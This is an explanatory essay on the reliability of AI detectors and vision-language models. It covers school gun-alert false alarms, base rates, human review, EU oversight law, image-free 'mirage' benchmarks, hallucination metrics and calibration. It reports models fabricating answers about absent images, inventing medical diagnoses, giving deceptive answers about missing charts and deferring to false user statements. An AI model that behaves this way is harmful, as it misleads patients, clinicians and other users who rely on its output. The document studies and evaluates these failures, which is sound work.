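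An alert that doesn't require the police can still be a reasonable detection. Matthews points out that some of the alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A camera that detected the pistol on a police officer's belt would also have found a real gun, though nobody would need to call the police. So the figure doesn't show that the software misidentified 99% of the things it flagged, and it doesn't measure how many guns the software missed.

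However, it is nearly the right figure for someone deciding whether to send armed officers. That person wants to know how often an alert needs the police. Fewer than one in a hundred do, even after the company's staff have removed most of the mistakes. If the two figures cover the same flagged objects, fewer than 4 in every 10,000 led to a call to the police.

Such a low share doesn't require a bad detector. It can result from the base rate, meaning how common guns are among all the scenes the cameras record. Suppose that one scene in a million contains a gun, and that a detector catches 99% of guns and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other scenes. (These numbers are invented and much simpler than a real school.) Among a billion scenes, 1,000 contain a gun and the detector flags 990 of them. It also flags about 999,999 of the scenes without one. The probability that an alert is real is therefore

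$$P(\text{gun} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{990}{990 + 999{,}999} \approx 0.1\%$$

or about one in 1,000. Catching every gun would hardly change this. Cutting the false alarms to a tenth would raise it to about one in 100.

The chance that an alert is right can also change from day to day. Suppose someone has just phoned the school to report a student with a gun, and one in 1,000 scenes from the nearby cameras now contains a gun. In a million such scenes, the detector flags 990 real guns and 999 other things, so an alert has about an even chance of being right. The detector is the same as before, so a fixed policy of trusting or distrusting it would be wrong in one situation or the other.

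### When to act on an alert

How likely a gun has to be before someone should act depends on the action. Let $p$ be the probability that the alert is real, $B$ the benefit of acting on a real one and $C$ the cost of acting on a false one. Acting is better on average than doing nothing when $pB$ is greater than $(1-p)C$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

Suppose stopping a real gunman has a benefit of 10,000 units. Having a person look at the picture has a downside of 1 unit, so a look is worthwhile if $p$, the probability that the alert is real, is above 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. An armed response to a false alarm has a downside of 1,000 units, because it frightens students and could get one of them shot. Sending an armed response is therefore worthwhile only if $p$ is above 1,000/11,000, or about 9.1%. At one in 1,000, the alert easily justifies a look but falls far short of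 justifying an armed response.

This explains how an unreliable detector can still be useful. Its alerts are a good reason to take a small step, which can then supply the evidence for a drastic one. It also suggests what went wrong at Kenwood. By 7:17 reviewers had found no threat, so a gun was far less likely than when the alert arrived, yet the response became more drastic.

The units are the weak point of the calculation. Someone who thinks that preventing one school shooting is worth 2,000 false armed responses would get a threshold of about 0.05% and send officers at every alert. That valuation isn't absurd when children's lives are at stake, but it compares sending officers with doing nothing, and the school can also review the alert first, which took no more than two minutes at Kenwood. Sending officers immediately makes sense only if the harm a real gunman could do during the review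 outweighs about a thousand needless armed responses and their effect on how seriously people take the next alert.

Everyone at a school gains if the police stop a gunman, but a false alarm harms whoever was in front of the camera. The Banner reported that Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where the police had found him. A school board that counts only police hours when setting $C$ will set it much too low.

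### Reviewers who tire or defer

The best argument against relying on human checks is that people are also fallible, and that checking a detector makes them more prone to error. Reviewers who see hundreds of harmless objects for every weapon may stop expecting a weapon and dismiss a real one. They may also go along with the machine, assuming it detected something they missed. Experiments on over-reliance suggest that the danger is real. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wants schools to train staff to recognise the tendency to believe an automated alert even when the evidence contradicts it.

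Suppose a reviewer checks the invented detector's alerts and passes on 95% of the real guns and 2% of the false alarms. A second, equally accurate reviewer then independently judges the alerts that the first passed on.

| Stage | Real guns | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 990 | 999,999 | 0.1% |
| After one reviewer | about 940 | about 20,000 | 4.5% |
| After two independent reviewers | about 893 | about 400 | 69% |

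An armed response requires that at least 9.1% of confirmed alerts be real. Two careful reviewers can reach that share, but one reaches only 4.5%. If the second reviewer just agrees with the first, the share stays at 4.5%, even though the record shows that two people confirmed the alert. If a single reviewer gets tired and passes 20% of false alarms instead of 2%, the share falls to about 0.5%. Adding reviewers therefore helps only if they judge for themselves, which is hard to arrange when each can see what the last one decided.

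Every check also misses some real guns. The two reviewers together dismiss about 97 of the 990 guns that the detector found, nearly ten times as many as the detector missed. A school can reduce this number by telling reviewers to forward anything doubtful, but then more false alarms get through.

Information can also disappear as one person passes a warning to another. The alert began as a picture with a probability attached. According to the school system, the officer who arrived at 7:23 was responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. By then, the software's guess sounded like an eyewitness report, which normally deserves much more weight. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law recommends that dispatchers tell officers when a call started with an AI alert, and verify that the alert is still active before sending anyone. It also wants dispatch systems to log cancellations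 automatically. This last measure seems the most useful, because it would work even when a principal hasn't seen the message and a dispatcher is in a hurry.

### Errors that nobody reviews

Human reviewers can dismiss false alarms, but they usually can't catch a gun that the detector missed, because nobody looks without an alert. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed Josselin Corea Escalante, a 16-year-old student, at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used Omnilert. A student injured by the gunman sued Omnilert and the system's installer in May 2026. The complaint alleges that the system was running but failed to identify the handgun before he fired, and that Omnilert hadn't adequately disclosed how far detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and how much of the weapon is visible. Matthews notes that these allegations remain unproven in court.

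If they are true, no amount of care by the reviewers would have helped. A school can guard against misses only with something that doesn't depend on the same cameras, such as walk-through detectors or staff at the doors. Baltimore County has both, and describes its approach as layered. The danger is that an unquestioning attitude would lead people to relax the other layers because they believe the cameras are enough.

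Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions a district where an AI system identified six real firearms. Finding them was a substantial benefit if any would have been used, but judging the system also requires knowing how many guns it missed and how many false alarms people dealt with.

A trial can reveal some of this before anyone relies on the system. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tested Wi-AI, a weapons detector that uses Wi-Fi signals instead of cameras. Sensors near the entrances measure how people and their belongings disturb the signals, and software looks for patterns that suggest a concealed weapon. The detector had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said that it was "not near 95%", according to TechSpot's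 *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The school switched the detector off, is getting its money back, and still uses its walk-through detector. CurvePoint, which makes Wi-AI, said that the school had been a test site and not an operational deployment.

The check worked here, and it was a decision about the whole system rather than one alert. But 95% would have been a strange target. If it meant that the detector wrongly flagged 5% of students without weapons, a school of 2,000 would get about 100 false alarms every morning. If it meant the share of all verdicts that were right, it would be as uninformative as overall accuracy is in cancer screening. A school setting a standard for a supplier needs to specify how many false alarms its staff can review in a day and, separately, what share of weapons the detector must catch.

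The Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) describes a two-year statewide study, required by a 2025 law, of ways to detect deadly weapons in middle and high schools and report them rapidly to the police. At Kenwood, a wrong warning was able to bypass the people whose job was to stop it and reach the police. Faster reporting would make that problem worse unless cancellations reached the police just as fast.

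### Legal duties of oversight

The European Union has turned part of this view into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act's high-risk class includes many systems used in medicine, policing and education. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

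The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. In general, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though the Act allows exceptions in policing and border control. Separate verification matters for the reason the two reviewers illustrate. A gun detector that doesn't identify anyone would not come under this rule and may not count as high-risk at all, though its false alarms can have equally serious consequences.

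When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it scheduled these duties to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until, at the latest, 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 mostly covers what overseers can see and do. At Kenwood, the overseers could see the picture and cancel the alert, and they did so promptly. In their lawsuit, the students address what failed more directly by asking the court to bar the county and its schools from using Omnilert or comparable systems until there are adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

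## Whether correct answers show that a model is looking at the image

Buyers and regulators often judge how well a vision-language model reads images by its score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers. The score is evidence of this only if the model used the images to reach its answers. Take the question "Which lobe of the lung contains the mass?" The question implies that there is a mass, and a model that has learned where lung tumours are most common can name the most likely lobe without using the scan. It will be right fairly often, both on the test and in a hospital with similar patients, but wrong about every patient whose tumour is in another lobe. A reliabilist would say that its record shows how reliably it answers from the questions alone, and gives a doctor little evidence of how well it reads scans.

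### Counting objects that are not there

CHAIR, a measure Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, counts the objects a caption mentions that are not in the image. POPE, a test from 2023, asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a fork in the picture. It needs many questions about absent objects, because a model that always answers yes would otherwise score highly.

CHAIR treats every mention of an object as a claim that the object is there. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, point out that this is often wrong. The caption "a bench for people to sit on" doesn't mean there are people in the picture, and "no cars are visible" means there are no cars. The researchers collected captions from five models and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge from the text alone whether each mention was a claim. Two people checked 250 of these judgments and agreed with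 about 91% of them.

By this stricter count, LLaVA-1.5, from 2023, invented 28.2% of the objects it claimed were in a set of everyday photographs. Four newer models, also small, invented between 5.7% and 8.9%. The newer models more often name an object while hedging, denying that it is there or describing a purpose. These harmless mentions make up 4% to 5% of the objects they name, compared with 1.3% for LLaVA-1.5, and CHAIR wrongly counts about half of these mentions as inventions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the newer models, makes about five harmless mentions and six real inventions for every 100 objects it names. A count that was perfect except for CHAIR's flaw would put its error rate at nearly 9% instead of 6.6%. A developer using that count could improve the model's score just by training it to hedge less.

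### How language overrides the picture

*When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the language patterns a model has learned conflict with a picture. In one example, a photograph shows women playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the model must fill the gap in "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The words alone suggest volleyball, and a model may still give that answer when shown the photograph.

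To find out where such mistakes arise, they asked simpler questions about the same pictures. They compared cases where a model kept its text-based mistake with cases where the picture corrected it. These are the results for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model:

| Task | Kept the mistake | Corrected the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the right activity or object is in the picture | 92.9% | 98.7% |
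| Confirm who or what it goes with | 87.5% | 94.4% |
| Reject a false alternative, such as women playing volleyball | 16.1% | 59.8% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that a model can recognise the right evidence and still give the answer that the words suggest. That may be true, but the first two rows are weak evidence for it. The right answer was always yes for those questions and always no for the questions about false alternatives, so a model that said yes to everything would score 100% on both of the first two rows and 0% on the false alternatives.

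In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate weak perception from the influence of words. They generated 124 scenes, each containing an object that didn't belong, and edited each one to remove an object that people would expect to see. They then asked models whether these objects were present, sometimes after a sentence that contradicted the picture and began with "I suspect", "I believe" or "I am certain". Separately, they cropped the pictures to make the odd object easier to see.

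| Model | Odd object recognised in close-up | Robustness to false statements |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7 | 91.5 |

The robustness score is roughly 100 minus the percentage of wrong answers, averaged across increasingly certain versions of the false statement. InstructBLIP, an older model, scores about as well as GPT-5.2 on close-ups but almost always follows a sentence that contradicts the image. The close-up score overstates how well InstructBLIP sees, because it counts only missed objects. Across the whole test, InstructBLIP was wrong 59% of the time when it said an object was present.

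The newest models in the comparison are much harder to mislead. But the misleading sentence came from the user, so the test partly measures how readily a model defers to people. Deferring to a user is a different weakness from mentioning a fork that isn't in a picture of a plate of broccoli, which models tend to do even when nobody has misled them.

### Questions about pictures that nobody sent

Another way to test what a model gets from a picture is to remove it. For *MIRAGE*, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a test of 200 questions about pictures in 20 categories, including X-rays, newspapers, birds and circuit diagrams. They sent the questions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with no picture attached. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer mentioned the missing picture or expressed any doubt. An answer that did neither counted as a mirage.

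On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and, for another question, counted exactly ninety-eight people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, both with suitable anatomical details. Newer versions of a model sometimes produced mirages more often than older ones.

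The rate depended heavily on the wording. People who evaluate these models often add an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, because it tends to improve accuracy when there is a picture. When Asadi and colleagues added one, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The models detected missing pictures more often in the companies' chat apps than through developer interfaces, but adding a line stating that the message had one attachment removed this advantage. The prompt was partly at fault because that line was false, but ordinary software can cause the same situation if it records an attachment and then fails to deliver it.

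Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, including a brain scan, a heart tracing and a photograph of a mole, without supplying the images. They repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but the model usually reported disease, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs treatment within hours. The request may have encouraged this, since people seldom ask for a "final diagnosis" of something healthy.

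A failed upload could therefore send a healthy person to hospital. Wrongly reassuring a sick person may be worse. Given a Phantom-0 question about a chest X-ray but no image, GPT-5 wrote a report that found nothing wrong, which might have sent a patient with pneumonia home.

### Good scores without pictures

Asadi and colleagues next gave four models the questions from six well-known benchmarks without the pictures or videos. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the visuals. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest for the medical ones.

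They also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that handles only text, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On questions it had not trained on, the model beat every leading vision-language model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations referred to findings on X-rays and were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

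This is strong evidence that the wording of ReXVQA's questions gives away many of the answers, so a high score doesn't prove that a model is looking at the image. It is much weaker evidence that the radiologists and the other models relied on the wording, because they hadn't studied 100,000 questions from the same source. They may have answered by looking at the images.

A further experiment gave GPT-5.1 questions without their pictures, either with no comment or with a note saying that the picture was missing and asking for its best guess. The note made it less accurate. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the note in 23 of the 30 academic subjects and worse in five. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model told that the picture is missing guesses cautiously, while one that behaves as if it had a picture also uses subtler patterns in the questions. However, the note also asked for reasons,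 which may have changed the answers in other ways.

Whatever the cause, the result is a problem for benchmark designers, who often ask a model to guess without the picture and remove the questions it gets right. This would miss some questions that a model can answer blind when it isn't told the picture is missing. Some of the patterns may come from training data, since Gemini 3 Pro also did better on two benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark.

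### What the mirage score measures

Asadi and colleagues define a model's mirage score as the share of its accuracy that it keeps without pictures. If $A_0$ is its accuracy without pictures and $A_1$ its accuracy with them, the score is $A_0/A_1$. A model that gets 45% right without pictures and 60% with them scores 0.75.

This makes the models look blinder than they are, because some of those answers are just lucky. With four options per question, random guessing gets 25% right. Subtracting the chance rate $c$ from both accuracies gives the share of above-chance performance that needs no picture:

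$$\frac{A_0 - c}{A_1 - c} = \frac{45 - 25}{60 - 25} \approx 0.57$$

The correction is larger for yes-or-no questions, because guessing gets half of them right. A model that scored 60% without the images and 75% with them would have a mirage score of 0.8 but a corrected score of 0.4. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists entirely of yes-or-no questions in this study, which may help explain why the medical scores were so high.

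*MIRAGE* gives enough detail to correct the scores of three models on three benchmarks for chance. The chance rate is 25% for MMMU-Pro and 20% for the other two benchmarks, which have five options per question. Each cell shows the original score, then the corrected one.

| Model | MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | MicroVQA (microscopy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.63, 0.45 | 0.67, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.57 |
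| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73, 0.57 | 0.75, 0.64 | 0.71, 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.55, 0.35 | 0.49, 0.31 | 0.47, 0.25 |

The average falls from about 0.63 to about 0.47, which is still high for questions meant to test sight, but lower than the headline figure of 70% to 80% suggests. The counts also contradict a claim in *MIRAGE* that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without pictures was greater than the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro got 37.9% of the MedXpertQA-MM questions right without pictures and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points. On MicroVQA, the gain from pictures was also greater than the accuracy without them.

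Even with a corrected score, a model that rightly asks for the missing picture is marked wrong, so a low score can reflect good behaviour as well as good sight. A high score shows that a model could have answered from the text, not that it did so when it had the picture. A doctor could guess many diagnoses from the written case notes and still examine the scan. Asadi and colleagues accept this and say they don't claim that models never use images.

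They propose a remedy called B-Clean, which removes every question that any of the models in a comparison answered correctly without the picture. For the three models above, it removed about three-quarters of each benchmark. Much of that could be luck. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one of them would be right on

$$1 - 0.75^3 \approx 58\%$$

of the questions, even if the text contained no clues at all.

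Removing lucky guesses also leaves in the questions whose text steers the models towards a wrong answer. GPT-5.1 got 15.4% of the remaining MicroVQA questions right with the pictures, down from 61.5% before the removal and below the 20% expected from random guessing. That score should not be read as a measure of how well the model sees, and Asadi and colleagues warn against using these scores for anything except comparing the models they tested. The removal changed the ranking of those models on two of the three benchmarks.

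### Two possible causes of a mirage

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mirage Probes* that models sometimes answer without using the image, for two reasons they call "textual biases" and "spurious images". With textual bias, the model ignores vision because the question already makes the answer likely. With a spurious image, the question doesn't contain enough information to settle the answer, but it evokes typical visual details. The model forms something like a false picture from these details and answers as if it had seen them.

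They looked for traces of this in the internal calculations of two openly available models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, when the models did have a picture. They first asked each question with and without the picture. If the two answers agreed and used similar words, they labelled the answer given with the picture mirage-like. If the model said it needed the picture, they labelled the answer given with the picture not mirage-like. They then reworded questions slightly and looked for pairs about the same picture in which one wording produced a mirage-like answer and the other didn't. Finally, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the models' internal numbers to tell the two kinds of answer apart.

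On VQA-RAD, the probes were right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where guessing would give 50%. On the other two benchmarks, their accuracy was between 57% and 68%. A classifier given only the text of the answers usually did worse, so the probes were probably detecting more than the choice of words.

Another probe used the difference between a model's internal numbers with and without the picture, and reached 96% to 97% on VQA-RAD. But it may have learned little more than whether the model's two answers matched, because the labels depended on whether those answers were alike, and the internal numbers came partly from the model processing them.

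The evidence for two separate causes comes from differences between the benchmarks. Ben-Levi and colleagues measured how much the wording of a question $Q$ raises the probability that a model gives to the correct answer $a$, compared with the bare prompt $Q_0$, "What is the answer?":

$$\text{PHI} = \log p(a \mid Q) - \log p(a \mid Q_0)$$

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the wording typically made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, so the wording made the correct answer less likely. Yet the models also produced many mirage-like answers on VQA-RAD, and GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the questions that led to them needed the picture. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that spurious images cause most of the mirages on VQA-RAD, while both spurious images and wording cause them on the other benchmarks.

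This is a reasonable hypothesis, but one of Ben-Levi and colleagues' own tests failed to support it. If the mixture explained the weaker results on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, probes trained only on questions that people need a picture to answer should have worked better. They reached about 58%, which was no improvement. The researchers reply that a model may not need the picture for those questions, even if a person does. They also acknowledge that their labels rely on rules of thumb and that their results are correlations. Nobody has yet altered the supposed false picture inside a model and checked whether the model's answer changes.

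Better-written questions could stop a model from exploiting clues in the text, but they would not stop it from building a false picture from a question that contains no such clues.

### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI tested for mirages before Asadi and colleagues named them. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported results on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, with all the charts removed. Its earlier model o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing images, broken tools and other obstacles, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

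The improvement didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December, compares two later models on the same kind of test:

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing chart, strict rules about the form of the answer | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing chart, lenient rules | 34.1% | 54% |
| Deceptive answers in ordinary use | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI attributes part of the rise to prompts with instructions such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room to say that the chart is missing. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction and made up a number. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose by about 20 points when the rules were lenient. Businesses often demand answers in a strict format so that other software can read them, and that software may act on an answer before anyone sees it.

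The last row of the table shows how a single success rate can mislead. GPT-5.2 was much more honest than GPT-5.1 in ordinary use but much less honest about missing charts. Missing images are presumably rare in ordinary use, so they barely affect the average.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a related weakness in a later model. In conversations about health, GPT-5.4 asked for further details much less often than GPT-5.2 and did worse when important information might be missing. A model needs the same willingness to ask when an image is missing, though these conversations did not test that.

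These figures describe models released by March 2026, and the rates have both risen and fallen sharply between versions. Someone who depends on a newer model can roughly gauge its behaviour by sending it a few dozen of their usual questions with no picture attached.

### Words in silence

In speech recognition, silence is the equivalent of a missing picture. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper, OpenAI's widely used transcription model, and found that about 1% of its transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. They judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because the invented text added violence or false claims about someone. Inventions were more common when speakers paused for longer, which put people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, at greater risk.

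The usual measure of transcription quality, the share of words that are wrong, can easily miss invented sentences. Suppose 1,000 recordings contain 20 words each, and ten of the transcripts gain an invented sentence of ten words. That adds 100 errors to 20,000 words, which raises the error rate by half a percentage point. A doctor reading one of those transcripts could still find a symptom the patient never mentioned.

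Later work has measured the problem in recordings with no speech. Barański and colleagues (2025) played Whisper various noises and found that certain invented phrases kept recurring, so a program could find and delete them in transcripts. This takes little computation, but it would also delete the phrases when someone actually said them. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) traced more than 75% of the hallucinations on a set of city noises to three of the 20 attention heads in the part of Whisper that writes the text. Attention heads control how much weight each part of the input receives. Retraining those three cut hallucinations by over 80%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary speech.

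### Detecting and reducing inventions

A developer can ask a model the same question with and without the picture and compare the answers. If the answers are the same, the model may not have used the picture. Asadi and colleagues report that a companion study built this comparison into a system for reading heart images, along with checks between different types of data. The system stopped producing mirages and was as accurate as before, although the models inside it still produced them on their own.

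A single comparison can mislead, however. A model asked about the colour of a banana will probably answer yellow with or without the picture, even if it used the picture when it had one. Two different answers don't prove that it used the picture either, because made-up answers vary. Asked about the language of the same missing newspaper, Gemini 3 Pro answered Spanish under one setting and Chinese under another. It is more informative to repeat each version many times and compare the spread of answers, or to swap the picture. If a model still reports a tumour after someone substitutes a healthy scan, the report didn't come from the scan.

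A missing picture is easier to deal with. Before the model receives the question, ordinary software can check that a file has arrived, opens properly and isn't blank. This would prevent the most extreme mirages with almost no extra work, though a model could still invent details in a picture it does receive.

Other methods look for signs of invention while the model is writing. *Seeing Or Guessing?* (Clark, 2026) describes the Prelim Attention Score (PAS), from Los Alamos National Laboratory. When a model names an object, PAS measures how heavily the model relied on the words it had already written. A score near zero means very little reliance, so the object is less likely to be an invention. The method needs little extra computing because it uses numbers the model already produces.

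Hsu and colleagues tested twelve detectors, including PAS. They set each one to wrongly flag 10% of the objects that a caption correctly said were present, then tested it on harmless mentions such as "no cars are visible". PAS wrongly flagged 14% to 30% of these, depending on the model that wrote the caption. Detectors that had to be trained flagged 56% on average. Adding examples of harmless mentions to their training nearly solved the problem for LLaVA-1.5. For the newer models, this took five to ten times as many examples, and the detectors then missed more of the objects that captions had invented.

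The base rate matters here, as it does for gun detectors, because better models invent fewer objects. Suppose a detector catches every invention and wrongly flags 10% of correct claims. With LLaVA-1.5, which invents 28.2% of the objects it claims to see, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{28.2}{28.2 + 0.1 \times 71.8} \approx 80\%$$

With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which invents 6.6%, the same calculation gives about 41%, so most alarms would be false.

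Developers can also try to make a model rely more on the image. Some researchers have reduced hallucinations by increasing the model's attention to the image, but Fang and colleagues note that others found this didn't reliably overcome its tendency to answer from language patterns. Cropping the image before asking about it is simpler and can help with things that are hard to see. In *DO-Bench*, most models missed fewer objects when they received a close-up.

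A 2026 competition, described in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives a good idea of how well detection works in general. Twenty-seven teams had to mark exactly which parts of an answer about a picture were invented or wrong, in Chinese, English, French and Italian. The best average overlap between a system's markings and those made by people was 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match. If people mark 30 characters and the system also marks 30, of which 20 are the same, the overlap is 20 of the 40 characters marked by either, or 0.5.

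Even that figure is somewhat inflated, because a system gets full marks for an answer if neither it nor the people marked any errors, and the people marked none in 15% to 26% of the test answers. But the pictures and questions were unusually difficult, since many came from collections designed to provoke hallucinations, so the systems might do better on ordinary material.

Several of the competing systems used only the text of the answer, not the picture. They could detect some errors because invented passages often follow recognisable patterns, but they had no way to check whether an unusual detail was really in the picture. Anyone choosing a detector should therefore test it with the pictures swapped or removed, just as they would test the model it checks.

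## Whether a machine's confidence warns of its errors

If a system's confidence fell whenever it was wrong, people could decide case by case how far to trust it. A radiologist could accept a report marked 99% and check one marked 60%, without knowing what causes the errors. The school alert allegedly gave a 90% probability of a gun, a figure that would have been reliable only if about nine in ten such alerts were real.

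A vision-language model can give two measures of its confidence, and they often differ. Its internal confidence comes from the probabilities it computes for each possible next word. Its stated confidence is a number it generates as text when someone asks how sure it is.

### Measuring calibration

A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence $p$, a share $p$ of the answers given with that confidence are right. The usual measure of how far a system falls short is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

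$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 72 are right, and 100 at 60%, of which 60 are right. Then

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{100}{200}\,|0.72 - 0.90| + \frac{100}{200}\,|0.60 - 0.60| = 0.09$$

A system can have a low ECE even when its confidence is no help in finding its errors. This system got 132 of 200 answers right, or 66%. If it had given every answer a confidence of 66%, its ECE would have been zero, but nobody could have used that figure to tell the wrong answers from the right ones. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) warn about this problem in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*

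Many studies therefore add a ranking score called AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the example, the right answer has higher confidence in 32% of pairs and the two tie in 49%, so the score is about 0.57. A user who checked the less confident answers first would do only slightly better than one who checked at random.

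### Why a network can be confident and wrong

Training pushes confidence up. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer one on photographs in 100 classes. The large network was more accurate, but its ECE was 0.165, against 0.049 for the small one. Training reduces a loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the right label. A large network that already gets nearly all its training pictures right can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident. Raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99, for example, cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. During one stage of training, the error rate on test pictures fell from 29% to 27%, but the loss on those pictures rose because the network's probabilities got worse. Guo and colleagues said that they had found associations and could not prove the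 cause.

A network can also be confident about inputs unlike anything in its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for a very common type of network, whose layers replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Far enough out in any direction, each of the network's scores changes at a constant rate, so the gaps between them normally keep growing. If moving ten times as far out raises the earlier scores of 4, 2 and 1 for dog, cat and skier to roughly 40, 20 and 10, the confidence in "dog" rises from 84% to above 99.99999%, even though the input looks no more like a dog than before.

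The proof doesn't apply directly to photographs, because colour values have a fixed maximum, so an image can't be moved indefinitely far from the training data. But it shows that nothing in the design of these networks makes confidence fall as inputs become less familiar. Hein and colleagues lowered confidence by also training networks to spread probability evenly across the possible labels when given images of random noise. This also reduced confidence on photographs of unrelated subjects.

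Ovadia and colleagues tested milder changes by applying 80 distortions, such as blur at five strengths, to two standard photograph collections. As the distortion grew, the networks became less accurate and less well calibrated. The researchers also gave pictures without digits to networks trained to read digits, and most of the methods they tested still produced confident answers.

### Newer image classifiers

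These findings describe networks from 2019 or earlier, and newer networks are not always overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer designs are underconfident on familiar kinds of photograph. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than an older design (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher expected calibration error, or ECE (0.094 against 0.038). On a fresh collection of similar photographs, the ECE of the newer networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

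Part of the improvement comes from two errors cancelling out. Unfamiliar pictures raise a network's confidence relative to its accuracy, which can bring a network that starts out too cautious closer to the right level. But the newer networks' confidence also shifted less than that of the older ones. Their calibration stayed roughly stable even on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, where the older networks became far more overconfident. Hekler and colleagues warn against assuming that the same holds for medical images. On four medical collections, the type of network mattered rather than its generation.

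### Vision-language models

For vision-language models, internal confidence is usually the better guide, though not always. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, compared the two kinds of confidence in seven models on six multiple-choice tests. These are some of the ranking scores:

| Model | MMBench, internal | MMBench, stated | MMStar, internal | MMStar, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
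| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

On MMBench, a test of general abilities, internal confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well. Internal and stated confidence both do worse on MMStar, which is harder. On MMMU-Pro, which has difficult questions from academic subjects, the five openly available models scored between 0.32 and 0.57 for internal confidence, which made it useless or misleading. Stated confidence did better for at least four of the five. Some of the low scores for stated confidence may come from the method, because the researchers entered 50% whenever a model gave no number.

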